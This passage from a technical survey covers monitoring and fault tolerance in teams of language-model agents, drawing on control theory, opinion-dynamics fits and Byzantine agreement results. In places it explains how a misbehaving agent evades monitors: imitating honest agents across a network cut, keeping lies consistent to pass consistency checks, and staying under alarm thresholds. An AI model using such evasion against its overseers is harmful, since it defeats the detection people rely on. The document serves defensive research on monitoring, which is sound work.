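Every method so far compares a node's behaviour with a prediction, which comes either from a rule that engineers wrote down or from data recorded from a system that follows such a rule. A learned agent's behaviour comes from training, and often nobody can write down the rule it follows. How much this matters depends on what the agent does. A learned controller may steer a physical process that still obeys known equations. In a team of language models, which are neural networks trained to produce text, the process consists of the agents' own responses, so a monitor needs a rule for the agents themselves.

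### A learned controller on a known plant

A neural network could choose the command v(t) for the single node from the previous section, whose state follows x(t+1) = x(t)/2 + v(t). A monitor that receives the command can compute the residual x(t+1) − x(t)/2 − v(t) without knowing how the network chose it. If the state is 6 and the command is 8, the next state should be 11, so a reading of 9 would be evidence of a faulty sensor or actuator.

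But the residual is also zero when the command is a mistake. If the operator wants the state to stay near 0, a command of 8 is wrong, yet the node carries it out correctly. Physics gives engineers a nominal model for the plant (the process under control) but not for the controller. They can instead check whether the controller keeps the plant in a safe region.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* analyses this arrangement for a mobile-phone network. The state is each cell's load relative to its target, and a linear model describes how load shed by one cell reaches its neighbours. A learned controller manages the load. A monitor estimates the state and switches control to a simpler, verified controller when the state leaves a trigger region inside the safe region. Some measurements come from handsets, which an attacker may own.

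The main theorem assumes no noise, no reaction delay, and an attacker who can push the state in any direction the sensors miss. Under these assumptions, the monitor can keep the plant safe despite q corrupted channels, without interrupting the learned controller inside the trigger region, if and only if the plant is 2q-sparse observable. This is the same condition given earlier for recovering the state when some readings are false. The condition depends only on the plant and its sensors, so the guarantee holds whatever the learned controller does.

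The monitor may not need the whole state. If safety depends only on some combination Hx of the loads, the monitor can tolerate q corrupted channels as long as losing any 2q channels never hides a change in Hx. In a simulated ring of six cells with eight channels, it tolerates one corrupted channel if safety depends on every cell's load, two if safety depends on only one cell's load, and three if safety depends only on the total load.

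With noise, several states can fit the same readings. If the noise over the observation window has size at most v̄, the values of Hx for these states differ by at most 2v̄/γ, where γ measures how strongly the remaining sensors respond to Hx. A monitor that acts on the worst of these states stays safe, but it interrupts the learned controller needlessly unless 2v̄/γ is no larger than the margin between normal operation and the trigger. In the paper's example, γ is 0.913 and the margin is 0.1, so v̄ can be at most about 0.046.

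In a simulation, an attacker targeted two channels of the plant that can tolerate an attack on only one. A monitor that accepted an estimate the attacker chose never intervened, and the load left the safe region at step 16. The worst-case monitor intervened at step 13 and kept the load within 58% of the limit, but the attacker could still disable the learned controller.

Trusted measurements help most. With three counters that handsets cannot influence, the monitor can tolerate false data on all six handset channels. The paper derives that a monitor that reads only agents' messages cannot tolerate false data on any channel, even with models of the agents, because the attacker can reach every channel. A monitor of a language-model team often reads only messages, and it also lacks a reliable model of the agents.

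### Two rules for exchanging opinions

Researchers have tried to describe language-model teams with rules originally meant for people. In the DeGroot model of 1974, each agent's opinion is a number, such as the probability it gives to an answer, and agents update their opinions by linear consensus, the weighted averaging that the ring uses:

```
b_i(t+1) = Σ_j w_ij b_j(t)
```

The Friedkin-Johnsen model of 1990 adds a pull towards a fixed belief s_i, usually the agent's initial opinion:

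```
b_i(t+1) = γ_i s_i + (1−γ_i) [ α_i b_i(t) + (1−α_i) Σ_j w_ij b_j(t) ]
```

Here γ_i is the agent's stubbornness, α_i is the weight on its own current opinion, and the sum now covers only its neighbours. Suppose γ_i is 0.2, α_i is 0.5, the agent's opinion started at 0.3 and is now 0.4, and its neighbours' opinions average 0.8. The rule predicts 0.54. If the agent reports 0.64, the residual is 0.10. The pull toward the starting opinion only adds a constant to a linear update, so an observer can treat it like a known command. If agents followed either rule, the earlier methods would apply to them with little change.

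### A close fit to stated beliefs

The best evidence for such a rule comes from *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, March 2026), which fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen model to ten-round discussions. It tested six language models on 100 multiple-choice questions about common sense and 100 about choosing software tools. Each team had four, six or eight agents, including an attacker instructed to defend a wrong answer. Either every agent read every other agent's messages, or all messages went through a central agent. In each round, the agents stated a probability for every answer.

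The equation described the agents' answers well, although the agents did not compute it. Fitted to all rounds, it had an R² of 0.85 to 0.98 for the stated probabilities, depending on the model and question set. Fitted to rounds 0 to 7, it predicted rounds 8 to 10 with an R² of 0.77 to 0.97 and a mean squared error of 0.0023 to 0.031, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.05 to 0.18 in a probability. Refitting after each new round improved the predictions, which suggests that the weights drift during a discussion.

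### Beliefs that leave the initial range

If s_i is the initial opinion, opinions under either rule stay within the range of the initial opinions, because each new value is a weighted average of values already in that range. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (June 2026), Pokharel and Dantu found that opinions in real discussions often leave this range. Three agents in a ring, each reading one neighbour, diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms and revised their stated probabilities five times. The experiment covered ten cases and three language models, with three runs of each combination, for 90 runs in all.

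In one run, the probability of the correct disease rose from 0.60 to 0.93, higher than any agent's starting value. Probabilities went more than 0.10 beyond the initial range in 77% of runs with Llama 3.1 70B, 23% with Qwen3 32B and 27% with gpt-oss-20b.

Pokharel and Dantu also fitted each rule to two runs of a case and predicted the step-by-step changes in the third. R² was between 0.05 and 0.13 for DeGroot and between 0.04 and 0.12 for Friedkin-Johnsen. They then replaced the initial opinion with a hidden "anchor" estimated from the data. Of the three models, the anchor had good support only in Llama, where R² rose to 0.44. R² was 0.08 for Qwen and −0.94 for gpt-oss, and a negative value means that always predicting the average change would have been more accurate.

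Some of the escapes may be due to chance, since the agents sampled their answers at random. Each run has three initial reports and 15 later ones. If all 18 were independent draws from the same distribution, the highest would be one of the later reports 83% of the time. Given this and a tolerance of only 0.02, it is unsurprising that all three models left the range in about 75% of runs.

In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) removed this randomness by calculating an average answer from the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible digit. Repeated measurements then agreed to within 0.005. Each of eight small models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, received its own earlier probability for a claim and a peer's probability, then gave a revised one. Across 73,080 measurements, between 22% and 68% of each model's revisions after a peer's message fell outside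 the range between the two probabilities. When the two probabilities differed by at least 0.30, the model moved away from its peer in 5% to 24% of cases.

Dhayalkar interprets these moves as repulsion, which no set of nonnegative weights can represent. A pull towards a fixed opinion could also cause them. Suppose an agent at 0.5 has a peer at 0.8 and a fixed opinion of 0.1, and gives weight 0.2 to the peer and 0.3 to the fixed opinion. Its next value is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.44, so it moves away from the peer despite giving the peer positive weight.

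A linear rule with nonnegative weights and a fixed pull can take the agent out of the range only in the direction it would drift without a peer. It therefore cannot explain escapes against that drift, which Dhayalkar counted separately. These escapes made up 4% to 13% of revisions for seven of the models and 38% for the smallest.

### Bias and like-minded neighbours

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, also from June 2026, measured how much such a pull contributes. Their fullest rule is

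```
z(t+1) = λ_avg H z(t) + λ_0 z(0) + λ_b b
```

where z holds the agents' opinions on a scale from −1 to 1. H averages each agent's opinion with its neighbours', with more weight on neighbours who hold similar opinions. The bias b is a single opinion towards which all agents drift. The three λ weights sum to one, and without the bias and the preference for similar neighbours the rule is Friedkin-Johnsen.

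Groups of 30 agents discussed climate change, vaccines or gun control for about ten time steps, using small versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3. For each of the nine combinations of model and topic, the researchers fitted the rules to 24 runs and tested them on eight others. Including bias in the rules reduced the total error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%. Preference for similar neighbours and the pull towards initial opinions added little, and the weight on initial opinions never exceeded 0.04. The weight on bias was between 0.17 and 0.37. In several combinations, a rule that ignored neighbours predicted about as well as the full rule. The clearest exception to the benefit of bias was Gemma on climate change, where including it improved the prediction of the average opinion but worsened that of the whole distribution.

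*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from an earlier, longer experiment, in which 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents held discussions of 80 rounds. Disagreement shrank at about the rate that DeGroot's rule predicts, but the final opinions differed from its predicted consensus by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. When opinions were sorted into for, neutral and against, the rule was right 32% of the time, no better than guessing. The agents tended to turn against Bitcoin and in favour of veganism, even when most had started on the other side.

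### Can the results be reconciled?

| Study | Runs | What the rule had to predict | How opinions were measured | Friedkin-Johnsen result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abedini and colleagues | 100 questions from each of two sets, six models | Rounds 8 to 10 of the same discussion | Stated probabilities | R² of 0.77 to 0.97 |
| Pokharel and Dantu | 90, three models | Each change in a new run of the same case | Stated probabilities | R² of 0.04 to 0.12 |
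| Probine and colleagues | 288, three models | New runs of about ten steps | Scores computed from the text | Average opinion off by up to 0.13 to 0.43; 0.04 to 0.20 with bias |

Pokharel and Dantu used stated probabilities, as did Abedini and colleagues, so the way they measured beliefs is unlikely to explain their disagreement. They more likely disagree because one pair of R² values is for beliefs and the other is for changes in belief, which a monitor needs to predict to detect misbehaviour. Suppose an agent gives 0.90 to one of five answers and 0.025 to each of the others, then gives 0.86 and 0.035 in the next round. A forecast of no change has an R² of 0.996 for the beliefs, because the likely answer remains far more probable than the others, but an R² of zero for the changes.

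The attacker in Abedini and colleagues' teams also made opinions less likely to leave their initial range. An agent that is nearly certain of a wrong answer widens the range for that answer to almost the full interval from 0 to 1, and the range for the correct answer almost as much. The diagnosis agents were copies of one language model with the same instructions, so their initial opinions could be close together, making the range narrow and easy to leave.

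The two papers may have fitted nearly the same rule. Abedini and colleagues describe s_i in one place as the belief before discussion and in another as a private prior that may come from training. If their fit left s_i free, their rule was equivalent to the hidden-anchor rule, which allows opinions to leave the initial range.

Differences in task could explain why initial opinions matter in one study and not in another. On a common-sense question, an agent's first answer already reflects its training, so a pull towards that answer is hard to distinguish from a pull towards an opinion learned in training. Probine and colleagues could distinguish them because they assigned the initial opinions. They acknowledge that their text scores may account for part of the bias, since the scores agreed only moderately with human ratings. But Dhayalkar found a similar drift without scoring any text, so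 measurement error probably doesn't explain all of it.

These explanations are plausible but untested, because none of the studies computed both kinds of R² for the same discussions. The simplest account that fits most of the results is a linear rule plus a constant that depends on the language model and the topic.

### Giving agents a rule

A designer can prescribe a rule instead of estimating one. Yazici and colleagues told agents in the prompt how much weight to give their own opinion. These agents' final disagreement was 0.083, about half the 0.165 among agents whose prompts gave no such weight, but the group still ended up at the wrong opinion.

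A stricter approach moves the belief update out of the language model. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), a separate layer stores each agent's belief and updates it by an exact formula, a version of the Friedkin-Johnsen rule. A monitor that could read the belief and the incoming evidence could check each update without error.

The messages between agents still pass through language models, and each model distorts them differently. The GPT models exaggerated opinions in both directions, Llama shifted them downwards, and Claude amplified negative ones. The layer therefore has a nominal model, but the conversion between beliefs and messages does not. This resembles the vehicle that correctly carries out a wrongly computed command.

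### Which premises the evidence supports

The evidence partly supports linearity. A linear rule with a constant pull tracks a group's average opinion over about ten steps, but the escapes against the drift that Dhayalkar reported contradict linearity for single agents. In predictions one step ahead, DeGroot's linear rule also had errors 1.3 to 4 times as large as those of a rule Dhayalkar interpolated from the measurements. The DeGroot rule had a fixed weight of 0.5 and no bias, so the comparison does not show how well a fitted linear rule would have done.

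The weights are not fixed in general. Probine and colleagues found that, for one language model and topic, a few shared weights predicted new runs about as well as separate weights for every link. But Dhayalkar showed that the weight on a peer changes with the wording of the message, even when the stated probability is the same. In simulations based on measurements of one model, assertive wording led to an average belief of 0.30 and hedged wording to 0.61. In *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (Liu, 2026), messages from peers made GPT-4o agents' answers steadier from round to round in groups of five but apparently less steady in groups of three, although the result for three has no confidence interval.

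The same findings are evidence against modeling these agents with a low-dimensional measured state. A state should contain everything from the past that affects the next step, but two agents with the same stated probability can respond differently because they have read different words. Liu also found that peers' influence disappeared once their text left the prompt. The state of such an agent is closer to its whole prompt than to its last opinion, so a monitor that receives only opinions misses most of that state.

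By definition, an agent's deviation from any update rule can be written as an added signal, but this is useful only if the signal is zero for honest agents. If the rule is inaccurate, every agent has a nonzero signal, and the monitor cannot determine how much of it is due to misbehaviour.

Repeatability depends on access to the language model. Token probabilities, which give the chance of each next piece of text, are highly repeatable, but many commercial providers do not fully disclose them. Sampled answers vary between runs. If this variation had a known and stable distribution, a monitor could treat it as noise, but drift towards an opinion learned in training does not average out.

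### Honest agents with large residuals

Even a rule that fits well on average may lead to false alarms about honest agents. Preventing them requires an alarm threshold above nearly all of the honest agents' residuals, and the average error does not determine how high that is. For Gemini 3 Flash on the tool questions, Abedini and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.004 in rounds 8 to 10. This could mean an error of 0.063 in every prediction, or perfect predictions 99% of the time and an error of 0.63 in the rest.

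An engineer who knew only this average would need a threshold of about 0.63 to guarantee that no more than 1% of honest predictions exceeded it. An attacker could then shift a stated probability by more than half the scale in one round without triggering an alarm. Five honest agents undergo 50 checks over ten rounds, so even with a 1% false alarm rate, there is a 39% chance that at least one of them is accused if the errors are independent.

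Errors are often not independent, because an agent may differ from the rule in the same direction at every step. In Probine and colleagues' gun-control discussions, the fitted rule for Llama moves a neutral agent with neutral neighbours to about 0.25 in one step, while the rule for Gemma moves it to about 0.07. A monitor fitted to Llama would therefore compute a residual of about −0.18 for an honest Gemma agent. A CUSUM test, which adds up small deviations, would give stronger apparent evidence that this agent was misbehaving the longer the test ran.

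A rule based on averaging can also penalize an agent for correcting a mistake. An agent that alone finds the correct answer and moves from 0.2 to 0.9 in one round may have the largest residual in the team. An attacker that only states a false initial opinion, like a node with a false starting value, leaves no residual. In a team of four with one attacker, wrongly excluding the agent that found the answer leaves two honest agents and the attacker.

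The engineer could set the threshold from the residuals of teams known to be honest, provided that the language models, task and wording stay much the same. The fit figures from March 2026 are a poor basis for the threshold because every team included an attacker. An attacker that keeps repeating one answer is easy to predict, so including it probably lowers the average error below that of honest agents alone.

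## Which identifiability results hold for teams of learned agents

Most of the filters described so far stop working when nobody can specify what an honest agent should do next. The limits on identification can still apply, because each rests on two different situations that give the observer the same information. Such pairs can exist whether or not the agents follow a linear rule.

### The cut argument without linearity

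Suppose four language-model agents form the ring. Agent 3 has read a contract, and agent 1 needs to know whether the contract is still in force. Agents 2 and 4 carry messages between them. Agent 2 reports that the contract has expired, and agent 4 reports that it is valid. Two situations fit these reports:

- The contract has expired. Agent 2 is honest, and agent 4 behaves exactly as it would if agent 3 had called the contract valid.
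- The contract is valid. Agent 4 is honest, and agent 2 behaves exactly as it would if agent 3 had called the contract expired.

Agent 1 receives the same messages either way, so no analysis of them can reveal which agent is lying. In the linear ring, nodes 2 and 4 had to know two weights to deceive node 1. Here the misbehaving agent only has to respond as an honest agent would to a message it never received. Follow-up questions do not help if the misbehaving agent can answer them as agent 3 would, for instance by running a copy of the same language model.

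*Improved Connectivity Condition for Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Hesterberg, Lincoln and Lynch, 2015) gives the general proof. If a minimal vertex cut consists of two sets of nodes, A and B, and either all of A or all of B might be misbehaving, then no protocol can guarantee agreement, whatever the nodes compute. *Asynchronous Byzantine Agreement in Incomplete Networks* (2020) shows that the usual connectivity of 2k + 1 is necessary even for randomised protocols that only have to succeed with high probability.

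The argument depends on four premises:

- Everything agent 1 learns about agent 3 passes through the cut.
- A receiver knows which neighbour delivered a message but cannot verify who wrote it.
- The misbehaving agents can imitate the honest ones, including those beyond the cut.
- The observer cannot check the claim itself.

### Signatures, trusted nodes and reliable forwarding

A designer can make any of these premises false. Signatures stop agents 2 and 4 from altering agent 3's answer, but they do not show that it is correct. *SoK* (2026), a survey of markets in which software agents trade, makes the same distinction for ratings.

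Direct observation removes the cut, because agent 1 no longer needs agents 2 and 4 if it can open the contract itself. A trusted node in the cut also works, because the cut then cannot consist entirely of suspects. Hesterberg and colleagues give the example of a star, in which every message passes through the centre. Its connectivity is only 1, but if everyone knows that the centre is trustworthy, the working nodes can agree by adopting the centre's value, even if all the other nodes might misbehave.

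Many teams of language models already have such a centre, because one ordinary program passes all the messages and can keep a log. An operator who reads the log knows who sent each message, so no group of agents can hide another agent's messages. The cut matters more when the agents belong to different owners, or when they report on something the log does not contain. A channel that every agent reads helps less than a trusted log, but Khan and colleagues showed that it lowers the connectivity required for agreement.

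Hesterberg and colleagues prove that any two working nodes can exchange messages reliably if no minimal cut can consist of two suspect sets, which are sets of nodes that might be misbehaving. The sender sends its message to all its neighbours, and each relay adds its name and passes the message on. The receiver then considers each suspect set in turn and discards every copy that passed through it. If the remaining copies all agree, the receiver accepts their content. Agreement across the whole network is also subject to the one-third limit.

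This positive result requires no model of how an agent forms its opinions, so it carries over to learned agents better than the residual methods do. However, honest relays must forward messages unchanged. If a language model paraphrases a message, copies from honest relays will differ, so ordinary software should do the forwarding.

### Copies that fail together

Every positive theorem requires a list of the sets of nodes that might misbehave, usually "any k nodes". The theorems allow those k nodes to collude, so they don't assume independent failures. An engineer assumes independence earlier, when arguing that more than k failures are unlikely. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for panels of language models that approve infrastructure changes, is not quite right to object that classical Byzantine fault tolerance assumes independent failures.

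That argument is weak for copies of one language model. A team of seven can have at most two bad agents under the one-third limit. If each agent is wrong on 10% of questions and the errors are independent, the team exceeds that limit on 2.6% of questions. A team of 30, with a limit of nine, exceeds it on about 0.05%. But if the copies always err together, both teams exceed their limits on 10% of questions, and adding agents doesn't lower that rate.

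Real copies are close to this extreme, at least when they estimate quantities. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, analysed 2.51 million answers from 15 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The 529 questions asked for rough estimates, and the study measured errors in powers of ten. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation ρ of 0.906. The number of independent answers that N such answers are worth is

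```
N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1) ρ)
```

For 30 copies this gives 1.1. Using a team of 30 instead of a single agent reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. On any one question, the copies' answers scattered independently around the same wrong value. Three rounds of debate removed 93% of the scatter but left the shared error almost unchanged. A monitor that looks for disagreement would therefore compute smaller residuals after the debate, although the team was still about as wrong. The Florida turbine's three power readings had the same weakness.

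The result of Hesterberg and colleagues can accommodate joint failures because it allows any list of suspect sets. Suppose that all the copies of one model may fail together, but that only one model fails at a time:

| Agents in the cut | Can messages cross it reliably? |
|---|---|
| One agent on each of three models | Yes |
| Two copies of model P, one of model Q | No |
| Ten copies of P, ten of Q | No |
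| Ten copies of P, ten of Q, one of model R | Yes |

The second and third cuts fail because they contain only copies of P and copies of Q, and either group could be the misbehaving one. A designer therefore has to count models instead of agents, and each cut needs at least three different models.

Even three models may not be enough, because different models share errors too. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, the correlation between answers from different models was 0.591. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language-model judges was equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have been expected to produce fewer than one such item in the whole test. Using more accurate models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they share more of their errors.

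Shared errors can also make an outlier test flag the wrong agent. On a test of Colombian law, models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. On 14.1% of questions, the vote was wrong but at least one model was right, so a monitor that flagged disagreement with the majority would have flagged a correct model.

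### Estimating the shared error

Agreement between the agents' answers is not enough to estimate how often they fail together. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that models may agree because they reasoned independently or because they learned the same habits in training. A common remedy is to compare the answers with an outside reference, but *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) warns that the estimate is wrong, with no sign of the error, if the people who built the reference share the models' biases.

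Consistency checks can detect part of the shared error without a reference. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked 15 models to judge pairs of claims such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both is wrong about one of them. The check resembles a parity equation, because correct answers never accept both claims, however the model produces them. It also identifies the faulty agent, since the contradiction lies within that agent's own answers.

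The check cannot detect consistent errors, a limitation that resembles zero dynamics. An agent that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one gives a result of zero, so a malicious agent can evade the check entirely by keeping its lies consistent. When two models both accept both claims, they must share an error, and Gorbett and colleagues prove that the rate of such cases is the best lower bound on shared error that can be derived from the verdicts alone. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, the check revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted.

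They also tested whether choosing a checker from another model family helps, using simple classifiers that read verdicts from the models' internal activations. With one type of classifier, the error correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is because the overlap also depends on how often each model errs, so a more independent checker may be no improvement if it makes more mistakes.

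Discussion can weaken any independence that agents start with. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), Fadel, Fahs and colleagues compared groups of 25 agents that discussed contested topics for ten rounds with the same agents working alone. The groups ended with less varied opinions in 98 of 108 runs. The topics had no correct answers, so the study measured loss of independence, not error. Still, a limit on joint failures that held before a discussion may not hold after it.

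### Six weak agents out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the best-known apparent exception to the one-third limit in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*. They arranged seven agents in chains, trees, stars and other networks and made as many as six of them "malicious". With six malicious agents, the team's final answer was still correct on 70% to 90% of grade-school mathematics problems, depending on the network. On questions that test safety judgements, the range was 10% to 90%.

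These agents were at worst faulty, not malicious in the sense used here, and they were often right. The honest agent ran GPT-4o-mini, and the others ran GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model, with the same ordinary instruction to solve the problem. Before any discussion, the seven agents' average accuracy on the mathematics problems was at least 62.9%. Even if the strong agent never made a mistake, the six weak ones must have averaged at least 57%.

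The tasks also differ, because a lieutenant in the Byzantine generals problem can learn the commander's order only from what others tell him, while an agent that receives a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem can redo the arithmetic. This gives correct answers an advantage that voting does not, and one agent with a convincing solution may persuade six others. The original problem is trivial with six traitors among seven generals, because there is no other loyal general for the loyal one to agree with.

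Results from the star networks suggest that this ability to check may matter a great deal. When a weak agent was at the centre and the strong agent was a leaf, the team scored 80% in mathematics but only 10% on the safety questions. With the strong agent at the centre, it scored 90% on both. This fits the cut argument, since agents that cannot check an answer depend on whoever relays it. But each score comes from ten questions, so one question changes it by ten percentage points, and the questions were chosen to separate the strong model from the weak one.

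Zheng and colleagues also propose a method that gives more weight to confident agents. One version estimates confidence from a model's internal activations, using a classifier trained on answers marked right or wrong. In a fully connected network, this raised average accuracy from 14.3%, or one agent in seven, to 100%. The six weak agents did start this test with wrong answers, but they could not influence the classifier, which served as a trusted sensor. On test data, the classifier distinguished right answers from wrong ones in 84% to 95% of cases. It therefore identifies wrong answers, but the network experiments measure only whether correct answers survive, so they test tolerance, not identification of misbehaving agents.

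### Filtering by judgement

Another version of the method relies on the confidence that agents state. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), Lee, Yun and colleagues tested it against an adversary that always claims full confidence, and compared it with their own filter based on W-MSR. W-MSR discards extreme numbers, but text answers have no natural order, so in the new filter each agent solves the problem itself and scores every neighbour's answer from 0 to 1. It discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, provided they score below its own, and then revises its answer using the rest.

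Most tests used seven agents (four strong, two weak and one adversary) and F = 3. The paper calls both the weak agents and the adversary "Byzantine". The table gives the change in average accuracy over six rounds, in percentage points, across the networks tested.

| Questions | Strong model | Own scoring | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 competition mathematics problems | GPT-4o-mini | +0.4 to +3.0 | −17.5 to −8.7 |
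| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | −2.8 to 0.0 | −54.7 to −32.4 |
| 500 competition mathematics problems | Qwen3-4B | +5.4 to +6.5 | −11.1 to −2.8 |
| Five commonsense benchmarks | Qwen3-4B | +1.1 to +2.0 | −12.0 to −7.0 |
| AIME 2025 mathematics contest | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | −2.8 to −1.0 | −61.9 to −39.5 |
| HMMT 2025 mathematics contest, three adversaries | GPT-5.6-sol | −3.8 | −51.4 |

The averages include the adversaries, which makes the last row harder to interpret. The four honest agents in that test answered every problem correctly before the discussion; afterwards, they answered 93% correctly with their own scoring and 10% with stated confidence. The filter mostly preserves what strong agents already know. Its gains are small, and on the hardest questions the discussion slightly lowered the average.

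The networks were all (F + 1)-robust, here 4-robust, which is the most that seven nodes can achieve. That does not guarantee consensus under W-MSR with f = 3, whose sufficient condition, 7-robustness, would take at least 13 nodes. Lee and colleagues prove two properties for their weaker condition:

- A reliable agent always keeps at least one neighbour's answer, and no answer it keeps has a lower score than the lowest it gives to any reliable agent.
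- However the agents discard up to F neighbours each, there is still some agent whose messages can reach all the others.

Neither property ensures that the scores are right or that the agent whose messages reach everyone is honest. In a fully connected team with three adversaries, an honest agent that misjudges the problem might give the three other honest agents the lowest scores. It would then discard their answers and keep only the adversaries' answers. Both properties would still hold, so they do not support the paper's further claim that filtering leaves the reliable agents connected to one another. The paper acknowledges a related danger, that an overconfident agent may reject correct answers and stay wrong.

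The good results therefore depend largely on the agents' ability to judge answers, which the graph condition does not cover. The experiments also used only one kind of adversary, in teams of seven or nine. Like the earlier study, this one measures tolerance. Each discarded answer is in effect an accusation, but the paper reports only accuracies, not how often the accusations were correct.

### Checking reports against the world

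Robots can check one another's reports by repeating the measurements. *Lie Rarely, Lie Big* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) studies a team of robots that maps a grid of cells with unknown values. The robots share their measurements, and each can spend part of its limited budget re-measuring a cell that a neighbour has reported. The residual is the difference between the robot's reading and the neighbour's. Two honest readings of the same cell differ only by sensor noise, so the residual has a nominal model even though a language model chooses the robots' actions and no known rule describes its choices.

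The method works only if someone re-measures the cell. Suppose that robot j picks each re-check at random from at most E_j unconfirmed reports by its neighbours, and makes s_j re-checks while the report in question is waiting. The probability q that at least one neighbour re-measures the report satisfies

```
q ≥ 1 − Π (1 − 1/E_j)^(s_j)
```

where the product runs over the neighbours of the robot that made the report. For example, two neighbours that each make five re-checks from ten reports will catch it with a probability of at least 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. The bound rises with the number of neighbours that can check the robot, and falls when those neighbours have many other robots to check.

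In tests with four honest robots on a 36-cell grid, scripted robots that followed the random rule re-measured 35% of the least-connected robot's reports, against an average bound of 19%. Robots run by the language model Qwen3-8B re-measured 72%, against a bound of 41%. Their choices were close to unbiased. When the options included the watched robot's reports, those reports made up 72% of the options on average and received 75% of the re-measurements. In later tests with a compromised robot, the other robots re-measured its false reports about as often as its true ones.

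The number of re-checks was much less predictable. With the same instructions, a language-model robot made from 1 to 13 in one run, with an average of 8.2, while a scripted robot always made five. An engineer therefore cannot know s_j in advance, so the formula gives no guarantee until a rule fixes it. Anand and Pappas propose that the team stop accepting new reports at a deadline and that each robot reserve R_j re-checks for afterwards. The probability q is then at least 1 − exp(−Σ R_j/E_j), provided that robots further away do not use up the chance by checking the report first. With ten reports on each neighbour's list, the neighbours would have to reserve 23 re-checks between them to reach 90%. Anand and Pappas did not test this rule in their experiments. They also prove an upper limit on the map error that a compromised robot can cause without raising too many alarms, and this limit falls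 as re-checks become more likely.

Re-measurement can replace some of the connectivity that identification otherwise requires. In a test with six robots, the watched robot had between one and four neighbours. With one neighbour, the network has a connectivity of 1, too low to guarantee identification of even a single malicious node from messages. That neighbour could still test the reports by visiting the cells. Scripted robots re-measured 37% of the cells with one neighbour and 89% with four. Extra links help here by adding checkers, rather than by adding honest paths as in the cut argument. Language-model robots re-measured 84% with three neighbours but only 72% with four, again because their effort was unpredictable.

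This experiment comes closest to testing identification, because each alarm concerns a particular neighbour. The robot that re-measured the cell can rely on its own reading and attribute the conflict to the neighbour. A third robot that receives only the two conflicting reports cannot tell which is false unless it measures the cell too. A single alarm is weak evidence because the threshold allows a false alarm in 5% of re-checks, so each robot also runs a CUSUM test on each neighbour. The study records alarms and map errors but does not measure how reliably the robots identify the misbehaving neighbour, and the robots never act on what they detect.

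The approach requires a fact that the checker can verify directly. For example, a robot can revisit a cell, and an agent can open a contract or run a piece of code. Nobody can check a forecast this way before the event, because there is no outcome to measure yet.

### Naming the agent responsible for a failure

Research on failure attribution tests identification directly by trying to determine which agent caused a team's failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) gives a method the record of a failed run and scores whether it names the agent that human or other annotators marked as responsible, and the step at which the decisive error occurred. These scores match the definition of identification used for control systems much more closely than a team's final accuracy does.

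The label itself may be disputable. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that one failure can have several valid explanations. For example, one agent might write an ambiguous instruction and another might misread it, and either could have prevented the failure. Language models performed near chance at finding the decisive step in an earlier benchmark, which the paper attributes to the assumption that each failure has only one explanation. In a control network, the nominal model settles such cases. Without such a model for each agent, benchmark builders have to decide what each agent should have done.
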